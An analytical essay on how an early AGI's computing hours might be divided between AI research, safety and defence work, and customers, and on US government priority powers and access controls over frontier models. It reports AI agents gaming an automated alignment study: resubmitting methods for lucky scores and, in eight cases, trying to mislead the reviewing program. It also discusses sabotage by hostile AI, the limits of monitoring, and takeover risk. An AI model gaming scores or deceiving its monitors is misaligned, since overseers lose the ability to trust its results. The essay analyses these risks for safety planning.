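No laboratory follows the all-or-nothing plan. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, and a little under $2 billion on serving users. The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended. Of the $5 billion, only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models, and the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research. By 2025 OpenAI was dividing its compute roughly evenly between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and its total compute had grown about fourfold.

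One reason for the mixture is that revenue from customers pays for chips. Cunningham and colleagues include this as a separate feedback loop, in which better models bring in revenue, which buys more compute. Selling a copy-hour to an insurer therefore also adds to future capacity, so the advantage of reinvestment is only the growth it produces beyond what the sale would have funded. The toy model leaves this out and so exaggerates the case for waiting.

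Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, sketched how a leading company might divide its compute in a race to automate AI research. The forecast is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and Dean calls this split a best guess. The share for outside customers falls from 33 per cent in 2024 to 13 per cent at the end of 2027, while the share for experiments rises from 4 per cent to 35 per cent. Running the AIs that do the research takes only 6 per cent, because any more of them would have too few chips to test their ideas on.

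If every chip that runs an AI researcher requires nearly six more for experiments, then giving next-model research a tenth of the running example's copies would also tie up about 470,000 chips for experiments. Most of the computing time other users give up would therefore go to experiments rather than to running the AGI.

Deciding which research gets the chips is also much less orderly than choosing a value of s. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a well-known AI researcher who had left to start his own company. Less than two years later he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and shortly afterwards he went to OpenAI. The October 2026 Wall Street Journal report of these events, which Hindustan Times carried as *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley*, does not say that he left because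 of the cut. It also reports that Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, sometimes overrides the formal allocation process for projects he thinks important, and that Demis Hassabis, who ran the company's AI laboratory until August, was frustrated at how little compute went to long-term research.

The argument for reinvestment assumes that computing hours go to the work that will add most to later capacity. At Google, some of the hours seem to go where a founder wants them, and long-term research, which the argument should favour, has trouble getting enough. A real laboratory's g will be lower than what its best researchers could achieve if they were free to allocate the hours themselves.

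### What waiting costs other people

Someone whose cancer becomes untreatable next spring gets nothing from capacity that arrives the following year. A defender of reinvestment can point out that many more patients will benefit later, and that the figure of 23.5 already allows for exceptions. But the all-or-nothing plan implausibly assumes that every hour of useful work is worth the same. The first copies to work on cancer can take the most promising ideas, while the two-millionth is unlikely to find one that nobody has tried.

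Suppose instead that each doubling of the useful work done in a month adds the same benefit. With the other numbers unchanged, the best plan puts 24 per cent of capacity into useful work from the first day. That share rises to 100 per cent at the same switching point, 5.8 months before the end. The plan produces about 64 units in total, less than half the 136 from the all-or-nothing plan, but nobody waits 18 months for the first unit. It is a much better guide for an early AGI, and it still gives reinvestment the largest share at the start. Users' total compute can also grow while their share falls. In Dean's forecast, outside customers end up with more than 20 times as much compute as in 2024.

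After 18.2 months of full reinvestment, one company would also control 23.5 times the computing capacity it began with, and everyone else would have only its promise to share it soon. Cunningham and colleagues warn that rapid acceleration could turn small differences in skill between developers into large differences in power. A company will reply that if it stops, a less careful rival will take the lead. That may well be true, but every company in the race can say the same, and it gives the public no reason to trust the winner.

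The promise to share later is weak even if the company is sincere. The toy model has a fixed end date, but a developer that reaches month 18 and again looks 24 months ahead will find that the best plan is to reinvest for another 18 months, and it can repeat this forever. The public would need a date or a level of capacity at which the useful work has to begin, and someone other than the developer who can enforce it.

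Reinvestment may also increase the danger, so that h rises with s. Cunningham and colleagues point out that sudden jumps in capability leave less time for safeguards. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) ask whether human oversight can keep up with automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

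A defender of reinvestment can answer that better AI will help with safety too, and that the developer could reserve part of its compute for that work. Mint reports that about 6 per cent of Anthropic's research compute went to safety in a sample week in July. The answer is reasonable if the main risk is losing the AGI's own benefits, which is all that h covers. But a serious accident could also destroy things unrelated to the AGI, and no number of later copy-hours would make up for those. Reinvestment can therefore be a bad idea even when h is well below g.

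A date is a poor trigger for a danger like this. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes a threshold, under which companies would get incentives to move compute and talent from the risky work into new applications or safety if automated research becomes dangerous enough. In the toy model, this means switching when h gets too high, whatever the month. Somebody has to measure h, which outsiders would currently struggle to do. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details could show other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

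## Using it first for safety and defence

If a developer decides that automated AI research has become too dangerous, it can give its 100,000 copies of the AI other work. Ajeya Cotra argued in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that the copies should protect people from the next generation of AI. Cotra, now at METR, worked for years on AI strategy and grants at Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving.

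Cotra expects AI to eventually largely automate AI research. The systems that do this may be extremely useful without being very dangerous, but they would speed up progress so much that a decade or more of ordinary advances might arrive within a year or two. She thinks that, by default, there might be about twelve months between automated research and systems that nobody can control. She calls this period "crunch time" and wants as much AI labour as possible to move from AI research to protection during it.

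Cotra has several kinds of protection in mind. Alignment research tries to make AI systems honest and willing to do what people intend. Cyberdefence covers patching infrastructure and weapons systems. Giving defenders a new model before the public has it serves the same purpose. Biodefence means detecting new pathogens and quickly producing treatments and protective equipment. She also hopes AI can improve collective decisions, for example by finding a treaty that rival governments would accept. Customers are unlikely to pay for much of this, and she points out that society spends little of its income on biodefence or cyberdefence today.

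Cotra argues that AI can help counter the dangers it creates, just as the car gave criminals new opportunities but also gave the police a way to chase them. She admits that the comparison is imperfect, because the police did not have to adapt within twelve months.

The plan fails if AI goes from useful to uncontrollable too quickly. If this took only days or weeks, people might not even notice in time. The plan also fails if the first systems are very good at AI research but poor at everything else. This second problem is less severe for an early AGI, which by definition has broad abilities, and Cotra adds that a system good at AI research could help fill the gaps in its own skills.

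The window may also be much longer than she fears. Many economists expect AI to change the world gradually. If they are right, there is less reason to put defence ahead of cancer research. Research on controlling a superintelligence could wait, though patching software and watching for new pathogens would still be worthwhile.

### Between full speed and a full stop

Cotra treats pausing AI as a matter of degree, whereas people often discuss it as a choice between carrying on and stopping. A developer could devote any share of its AI labour to making AI more capable, from almost 100 per cent, which she takes to be the default, down to zero. She says people should do the protective work during a pause.

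The toy model of reinvestment, again with a four-month doubling time, roughly shows the trade-off if all the copies taken off AI research go to protection.

| Share of copies on protection | Capacity after a year, compared with the start | Protective work done that year, in person-years |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 8.0 times | 1,400 |
| 10% | 6.5 times | 123,000 |
| 50% | 2.8 times | 369,000 |
| 100% | No change | 420,000 |

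Raising the share devoted to defence from 50 to 100 per cent adds only about 14 per cent to the year's protective work, because at 50 per cent the other copies keep improving AI, which also enlarges the workforce available for defence. The choice has a larger effect on how far AI advances by the end of the year, and therefore on the threats defenders face.

Cotra fears that companies will put only about 0.1 per cent of their AI labour into safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very smart people might assign just 100 of them to it. That could be more than it had working on safety before, but it would be tiny compared with the pace of everything else. She thinks the plan is more likely to fail this way than because alignment turns out to be too hard.

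She would stretch the twelve months to ten or twenty years if she could. She would rather move forward slowly than stop for a decade and then restart, because restarting could bring a sudden jump in capability. She might accept somewhat more capable AI if the improvement were mostly in a skill such as biodefence.

### What to defend first

Even half of an early AGI's capacity might not be enough to address everything that could go wrong. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025) lists the main dangers and opportunities, including AI takeover, new weapons, a small group seizing power, one set of values becoming permanent, the treatment of digital minds, claims to resources in space, and damage to people's ability to reason together.

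MacAskill and Moorhouse ask which of these problems people can leave to later and better AI. If AI is about to transform drug discovery, for instance, searching for drug candidates by hand today has limited value. Waiting is a mistake if the danger will arrive before the better AI does, if the chance to act will have passed by then, or if the solution will take years to put in place, however capable the AI that designs it. They were writing about preparations people can make now, but the same tests can rank uses of copy-hours.

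| Protective work | When the danger comes | Delay before the work protects anyone | Could a later model do it instead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching software | When attackers get a similar model | Short, once owners install the patch | Probably too late |
| Aligning the next model | When the developer starts to use that model | Short | No, because the later model is the danger |
| Biodefence | Possibly early | Long, for factories and stockpiles | It could improve the designs but not recover the building time |
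| Agreements to share power | Before anyone has a decisive lead | Long, for negotiation | No, because the winner would have little reason to sign |
| Defence against nanotechnology | Probably late | Unknown | Probably |

A developer should therefore set each deadline by counting back from when it expects the danger to arrive. If it expects engineered pathogens to become a serious threat in month 18, and a factory for protective equipment takes 15 months to build, the copies must finish the design by month 3. If attackers will have a comparable hacking model in month 6, and owners need a month to install patches, the patches must be ready by month 5. The biodefence design is due first, even though the pathogens are expected a year later. For the same reason, Cotra would start building stockpiles well before crunch time.

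Power-sharing agreements have to be made before one side wins the race, because the winner no longer has a reason to share. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that, before then, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the world's future power and resources to a one-in-five chance of getting all of it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also favour better decision-making in general, because it would help with many dangers, including ones nobody has thought of. But early copies may be bad at this. Cotra expects AI to improve fastest at tasks where success shows quickly, such as writing code, which a developer can test in seconds. It may take decades to learn whether a treaty was wise.

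More copies of the AGI will not always speed up the work. Cotra gives the example of a deep theoretical problem that takes several insights, each depending on the one before. A hundred copies can search for the first insight in parallel, but they cannot start on the second until one of them has found the first.

### Automated alignment researchers

Some evidence now suggests that AI labour can do part of this work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten known faults in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). Two of the three researchers were affiliated with Anthropic.

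For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to train the fault out of a small open model. Each proposal got about half an hour of training on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on several tests. The agents could read and build on one another's results, but they could not copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that significantly damaged the small model's general abilities.

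For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. But in two runs on sycophancy with the full system, the best methods closed only 23 and 29 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults, and gave each up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favours the AI, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But a developer with plenty of copy-hours can make that many attempts. An agent cost about $4 an hour in inference, compared with $150 for a researcher. At those rates, a full 48-hour run by five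 agents costs at most $960, plus the chips for the experiments, while one researcher's eight hours cost $1,200.

In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version of Opus scored 65 per cent on an audit covering the ten faults, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The result matters for Cotra's plan, in which each generation of AI helps to make the next one safe.

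Researchers already knew how to measure all of the faults. Chen and colleagues expect harder problems to appear only when an AI works for days on end, which would make each test of a remedy take much longer. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. If so, a fixed safety share could be adequate in the first month of crunch time but much too small by the tenth.

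### Mistakes that look like results

Copies may also produce a lot of incorrect safety research. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could happen even if the AI is not trying to sabotage anything. They work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

Much alignment research has no clear test of success, and people judge it badly. Researchers can measure how often a model lies in an experiment, but they cannot safely give it a real chance to seize power, so someone has to judge how much the experiment shows about what it would do then. If developers train AI on human approval of such judgements, the AI will learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice and keep making the ones they miss.

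Combining many test results is also less reassuring if the tests share the same gaps. Suppose a dangerous model has a one-in-ten chance of passing each of three safety tests. If the tests are independent, its chance of passing all three is one in a thousand. If copies of one AI designed all three and left the same gap in each, the chance could be as high as one in ten. Ten times as many copy-hours would then produce many more tests but might not improve safety. Chen and colleagues saw a mild version of this problem when they found that 98 per cent of the methods for sycophancy relied on one basic technique.

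In most sciences, later work exposes such errors, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that in alignment a developer could release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. They also list dividing resources between research directions among the tasks that people judge badly. A developer therefore cannot set the safety budget by asking copies of its AGI how many of them should work on safety.

An AI that was actually hostile would be worse still. Cotra argues that giving such a system work on vaccines would be no safer than giving it work on alignment, because an AI that might later want to threaten people with a pathogen has a reason to do poor work on vaccines too. She is fairly optimistic that monitoring and other controls could get useful work out of early systems that nobody fully trusts.

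Chen and colleagues had to do some of this monitoring themselves. They caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 per cent). In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the program that reviewed its plans. None of the 39 became a reported result. But the reviewer that confirmed the cheating was Claude Opus 4.8, like the agents it was checking, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

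Human checking is more independent, but reviewers would soon be unable to keep up. If half the copies in the running example worked on protection, they would supply 8.4 million copy-hours a week. Spending one minute checking each copy-hour of work would take 3,500 full-time reviewers, about a third of the number of people Epoch AI estimates the leading AI companies employ. Developers would have to check a sample, concentrating on work that could do serious harm if it were wrong.

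### Twenty per cent of what?

OpenAI made the best-known promise to set aside computing power for safety. In July 2023 it created a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI far smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later the company disbanded the team. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, citing six people familiar with the team's work, that it never received anything close to that amount and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker in 2026 put the team's share at about 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware.

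The promise was also hard to interpret. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the end. The promise covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. In the running example, 20 per cent of today's 800,000 chips is 160,000. If the developer later has four times as many chips, those 160,000 are 5 per cent of the total. If it also spreads the promise out at 5 per cent a year, it can keep its word by giving safety 40,000 chips, or 1.25 per cent of the larger total.

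In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety. Budgets cover salaries as well as compute, so a company could hire a large safety team and still leave it short of chips. Jan Leike, who led Superalignment with Ilya Sutskever, complained when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

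By October 2025 the leading companies all planned to use AI to make later AI safe, but none had committed a particular share of AI labour to this, according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra. Anthropic's 6 per cent safety share was measured over one week and is not a commitment.

Any binding figure needs a definition of safety work. Two of the ten faults that Chen and colleagues studied were hallucination, in which a model makes claims its sources do not support, and prompt injection, in which it obeys instructions hidden in a document. Fixing either makes a model both safer and easier to sell. A company that can count all such work can reach 20 per cent without doing anything extra, but one that can count none of it has less reason to do useful safety work. A sensible rule would require companies to report commercially useful safety work separately, and would apply the minimum only to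 the rest.

Auditing copies should at least be easier than auditing people. Cotra imagines inspectors asking each team leader at a company what the team is working on, and doubts that regulators have enough technical experts for the job. But a developer can log every instruction it gives a copy. Anthropic's automation index already depends on a sample of internal tasks. An outside auditor could draw its own sample and sort it by purpose, preferably with another company's model. The auditor would also have to check the number and age of the chips used for experiments. Otherwise, a company could meet its target with copies that lack good chips to run their tests on.

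### Rivals who would have to agree

A company that devotes half its copies to protection falls behind one that doesn't. On the toy model's assumptions, if two developers start level and only one does this, the other will have almost three times its capacity after a year. If both devote half, they stay level. Wiblin suggested to Cotra that companies could sign a contract to do this.

Cotra expected such a contract to run into serious antitrust problems, since competitors would be agreeing to hold back. Wiblin thought lawmakers might grant an exemption, or a government could coordinate the companies. Either would deal with the antitrust problem, but somebody would still have to define safety work and check the figures. A company outside the agreement could also keep all its copies working on building better AI.

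Even a company willing to shift its AI to safety work might do so too late. Cotra doubts that a large corporation can redirect most of its effort overnight, and would like the share of AI labour spent on safety to rise steadily as the AI improves. She also wants companies to report how they divide human labour, internal inference and fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) between safety and capability. A public schedule would help outsiders notice a missed target while they still had time to object. For example, a developer whose safety share is now 6 per cent could promise 15 per cent once AI leads half of its research, and 50 per cent once it leads nearly all of it.

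### Buying the hours from outside

Foundations could pay for protective work, so it does not have to depend on the developer's generosity. Cotra said that more than 80 per cent of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to salaries. She thought that in a few years most of the money might go to AI labour instead, and that during crunch time a foundation might spend billions of dollars on AI labour very quickly. At $50 per copy-hour, $1 billion would buy 20 million copy-hours, or nearly 10,000 person-years. The foundation would decide for itself what counted as safety and would have no product of its own to protect.

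A developer with a long lead might refuse to sell its best model, keeping it for internal use and offering customers something only slightly better than its rivals' products. Cotra thinks this is unlikely at the beginning of crunch time, because she expects the leading companies to be within about a month of one another and under pressure from investors to earn money. If AI research then accelerates, a small lead could grow quickly, and a foundation that waits for certainty may no longer be able to buy access to the best model.

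The price could also be far too high. A developer that sells an hour gives up using it for its own research, and if it believes in anything like the four-month doublings of the toy model, it will charge a great deal. Cotra proposes hedging by owning assets that gain value when compute becomes expensive. A foundation could buy shares in Nvidia or other companies exposed to AI. Suppose it has $1 billion, puts half into such shares, and sees them rise fivefold while the price of a copy-hour rises tenfold, to $500. It then has $3 billion, enough for 6 million copy-hours. With only cash, it could buy 2 million.

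Owning the chips is a closer hedge, because a chip can do the same amount of work whatever the market price of an hour. The foundation could rent its chips to businesses in ordinary times and take them back for crunch time. But it would still need the model. Cotra notes that it might have to strike a deal with a developer to run the latest AI on its hardware, and it would do well to sign that deal before the hours become precious. (A foundation with half its money in chip companies would also profit from the race it was trying to make safer, which could affect its judgement about when to call for a slowdown.)

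Foundations are not set up to spend like this. At Open Philanthropy, Cotra said, a junior employee usually found a grant and then had to get it through up to four layers of approval. Wiblin also worried that a foundation might spend $10 billion on a false alarm. Cotra would have a foundation start smaller, by keeping separate accounts for AI labour and regularly testing which of its grantees' work AI can do. It could then buy more AI labour wherever the results were good, and would have some experience of buying copy-hours before deciding whether to spend billions.

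## Letting the government set the order

A government can make a developer sell copy-hours for protective work and can decide which customers the developer serves first, whereas a foundation that wants those hours needs a developer willing to sell them.

Letting the government set the order could help in an emergency. If an attacker has broken into the control system of a regional power grid, the grid's owner may need thousands of copies of the AGI today. It may not have the cash to outbid a bank, and it has no time to apply to a committee. Hayek defended prices because useful knowledge is scattered among many people, but perhaps only a few intelligence officials know about a foreign attack. They cannot explain the threat to bidders without revealing the secret, but they can tell the developer to serve the grid first.

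Whoever decides whether air defence, cancer research or tutoring comes first must also be accountable for that decision. Voters can remove a government that decides badly, but they cannot remove Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, told Congress that Amodei "shouldn't have a sole decision-making over what we do", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*. A government can also give every developer the same instruction, so that none falls behind its rivals by obeying.

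### Priority orders

The United States already has a law for putting some customers first. The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, lets the president require companies to fill contracts for national defence before their other work. The Commerce Department runs the main scheme for this.

Officials call a contract under this scheme a rated order. A DX-rated order comes before DO-rated and unrated orders, and a DO-rated order comes before unrated ones, according to *Subpart 11.6* of the federal procurement rules. Orders with the same rating have equal priority. With some exceptions, a supplier must accept and fill every rated order it receives (Code of Federal Regulations, 2003). In an emergency, the government can also set a deadline for the supplier's answer, according to the later text of the regulation on CustomsMobile.

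Suppose the developer in the running example sells 5 million copy-hours a week and uses the other 11.8 million itself. In the first week, it has no rated orders. In the second, the government places a DX order for 1 million hours of work on missile-warning software and a DO order for 3 million hours of power-grid patching. In the third, the government raises the DX order to 3 million hours. The developer divides whatever remains among its other customers in proportion to what they ordered.

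| Order | Rating | Week 1 (millions of copy-hours) | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Missile-warning software | DX | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Power-grid patching | DO | 0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Drug research | None | 4.0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Tutoring | None | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The drug company and the tutoring firm lose 80 per cent of their hours in the second week and all of them in the third. They may have no claim for damages, because section 707 of the Act protects a supplier that breaks another contract in order to comply.

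The government still has to pay. By default, a supplier may refuse a rated order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale. At $50 per copy-hour, 3 million hours of patching would cost $150 million, but the government would not have to outbid the drug company for those hours.

The developer could take the hours from its own research instead of from its customers. The ratings rank orders, and a company's work for itself is probably not an order, so the developer would have some choice about where to cut. If it wants to build the next model as fast as possible, it will cut its customers' hours. A supplier can also pass a rating on to its own suppliers, so a developer that rents chips could displace a cloud provider's other customers, including firms that have never used the AGI.

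Two ratings allow only a coarse ranking of a whole country's needs. If hospital patching and grid patching are both rated DO and there is time for only one, the ratings do not determine which comes first. Each agency also has a reason to ask for DX, the higher rating.

Which uses get priority depends on what counts as national defence. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) includes protecting and restoring critical infrastructure, so patching a power company's software should qualify. Tutoring should not, and the case for cancer research would be weak. Officials could argue that research on the next model qualifies because the country has to stay ahead of China. If they succeeded, a law meant for emergencies would give priority to the use that already takes most of the compute.

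### Whether the Act reaches AI

In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) writes that the government's legal power to demand priority access to an existing AI product is well established. Agencies regularly use priority orders to buy software and computing services. Such an order would put the government at the front of Anthropic's queue for the same model everyone else gets.

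The Act also gives the president a broader power to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he or she thinks national defence requires. In the Korean War, the government used it to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian producers. This is closer to what rationing an early AGI would require, because officials could divide the hours among all users instead of only moving their own orders forward. But the government has hardly used the power since then, so nobody knows how broadly courts would let officials apply it.

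Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, officials must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that they cannot otherwise meet defence needs without significant disruption and hardship. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026) quotes both conditions. They apply to a "material", but the allocation power also covers services, so it is unclear whether they would protect an AI company's customers.

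If a developer kept an early AGI for internal use, the government's clearest power might also not cover the model it most wanted. By default, a company can reject a rated order for a service it does not perform, so a developer that sold the public only a weaker model could say that access to its best one was not a service it offered. The Commerce Department can direct otherwise, but Rozenshtein thinks the government's case weakens as its demands move away from priority access to existing products.

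Officials have threatened to use the Act against an AI company, though the dispute was over terms of use, not scarce computing time. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and demanded that Anthropic let the military use Claude without the company's restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) cites people familiar with the meeting who said officials threatened to invoke the Act if Anthropic refused. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea by that Friday. Hegseth instead announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries.

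### Fifty organisations and seventy more

Six weeks later, the same government wanted Anthropic's newest model. In early April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and instead gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had a comparable tool.

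Several government agencies wanted to join. The Energy and Treasury departments help protect the power grid and the financial system, and Mythos could show them where companies and local governments were vulnerable. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* quotes an unnamed official as saying that every agency except the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's technology. Agencies therefore disagreed about Anthropic. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, told Axios that when officials regulate by contract, the agency that negotiates the contract gains a huge amount of power. When its negotiations fail, other agencies look for exceptions.

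Later in April, Anthropic planned to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos. The White House opposed the plan, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which cites an unnamed official in a Bloomberg report and an earlier Wall Street Journal report. The official reportedly said that more users meant more opportunities for misuse, and that Anthropic might not have enough compute to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's own work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic espionage and protects government systems, was already using Mythos.

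These reasons are worth separating, because doubling the number of Anthropic's chips would have answered only the worry about compute.

The security worry had some support, since a small group of unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the programme. But keeping 70 organisations out also leaves them less secure, because they cannot use the model to fix their own flaws. Whether the exclusion makes people safer depends on how likely each new user is to leak the model and how many flaws that user would patch. The officials have not published an estimate of either.

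There is less evidence for the capacity worry. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* cites the Journal as reporting that David Sacks, then an AI adviser to the White House, and other officials believed Anthropic had less compute than its competitors. Anthropic responded on the record that "Compute is not a constraint".

Both sides could have been right. Anthropic was short of compute overall, but it could probably have found enough for 70 more organisations by taking chips from other customers or its own research. The officials' worry makes sense only if Anthropic would not move those chips. If Mythos had a fixed block of capacity, divided equally, going from 50 to 120 organisations would have cut each one's share by 58 per cent.

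Even then, their remedy was excessive. A priority order would have put the NSA first and let the 70 companies use whatever was left. Anthropic could also have promised the agency a minimum number of hours. Either measure would have dealt with the shortage without excluding anyone, so only the security worry could justify a refusal.

The official's reported worry about compute is also a rare sign of a government treating a frontier model's time as scarce and trying to protect its own share. The government was using the model while also having a say in who else could use it, and an early AGI would make this conflict of interest worse. If the AGI found a flaw in a widely used operating system, the flaw could be patched, but an intelligence agency might prefer to keep it secret and use it for spying. A "defence first" policy would need to specify who is told about such flaws.

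### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework for the government and companies to evaluate frontier models together. A week later Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards, to the public. On 12 June the Commerce Department required Anthropic to keep both models from any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic responded by switching them off for all customers until the department lifted the controls on 30 June. These dates come from *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, an analysis Harris and Cho wrote for Congress.

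The administration's reason was national security, and there is no sign that it wanted to save compute. The controls show how badly a simple ranking of users can go wrong. Putting Americans before foreigners sounds easy to apply, but the department's order left American hospitals and power companies without the models too. Anthropic presumably could not check the nationality of every user in time. (Many of its American customers also employ foreigners.)

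The controls also came at an awkward time. On 23 June, while they were in force, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warned that AI capable of supercharging cyberattacks was months from public release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Five Eyes alliance warns frontier AI cyber threats are ‘months’ away*). If the alliance was right, eighteen days was a noticeable part of the time defenders had left.

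A government emergency power over an early AGI would therefore need a fallback. If the developer cannot tell which users are eligible, those already doing protective work should keep their access while it finds out. Shutting everyone out until then would halt that work.

### Who approves the partners?

OpenAI had its own consortium, called Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. In June it said it would limit new models to "trusted partners" to comply with government requests. The administration had asked it to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, then its newest model. The companies still appeared to be choosing the partners.

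That became less clear in July, when CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said that the administration was now dictating who got the latest models. One person said that future releases would need explicit government approval for each partner. An unnamed White House official replied that testing was voluntary and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

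Other outlets soon dropped the caution. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, relied on CNBC's report to state as fact that the partner lists of Glasswing and Daybreak now required government approval. The public record supports only the weaker claim that the government asked OpenAI to limit access and OpenAI agreed.

The difference between asking and ordering may not matter much to a company, though. Anthropic had just lost the use of two products for eighteen days. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein quotes, observed that having a power sometimes gives enough leverage without using it. A developer in that position could treat a voluntary request as binding, and the White House official's statement would still be literally true.

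Some of the confusion concerns Gold Eagle, a government clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity that the administration launched the same week. One of CNBC's sources said it would let the White House decide which companies got new models. Industry associations instead wrote in a July letter that it brings companies and agencies together to find and patch vulnerabilities quickly, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). A clearinghouse could do both, but only the patching is in the public description.

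The associations also warned that Gold Eagle relied on a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats. That law had lapsed twice within a year. In September Congress extended it into early December in a stopgap budget that also extended authorities for defence production, as The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* noted. Emergency powers are less useful if Congress has to renew them in a budget deal every few months.

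By September, membership of the trusted-partner programme had become valuable because partners get the most advanced models before the public does. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* suggested that membership was among the most sought-after in corporate America, but reported confusion about how the list worked. A bank on the list can patch its systems before its competitors do. If it can also use the model for ordinary business, it gains a commercial advantage unrelated to defence.

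The government's framework for reviewing new models was secret too. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the White House to publish it. Large companies had seen the rules in advance, while the government had largely left out open-source developers, who release models that anyone can download and run. Secrecy about how officials test models puts smaller developers at a disadvantage, just as secrecy about the list of who may use a model early disadvantages smaller customers.

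None of these lists includes the number of hours a partner gets. In 2026 the government mostly influenced who could use a model at all, mainly for security reasons. A hospital on the list for an early AGI would gain little if the first ten partners used up the week's copy-hours.

### Allies and the limits of an election

Foreign users cannot vote out the government that ranks them. The argument from accountability therefore applies to an American hospital but not to an Australian one, even if both run the same software and face the same attackers.

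In October the White House was reversing a decision to block British officials from testing advanced US models, according to a Telegraph report cited in Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). In November Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, said that Australia should get priority access to the most capable American AI and that the administration had been wrong to withhold Mythos from Five Eyes partners (HeadTopics, *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*). In the same article, David Wroe, who works on AI security at the Australian organisation Good Ancestors, welcomed her remarks but said he understood why American companies and officials were careful about access. The administration has not adopted Trahan's proposal.

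The allies have a good security case for access. When British testers find a flaw in a common operating system, the maker's repair can also protect American users. Attackers can also reach an American company through an allied one. Giving more governments access adds to the risk of leaks, but the Five Eyes already share intelligence that is at least as sensitive.

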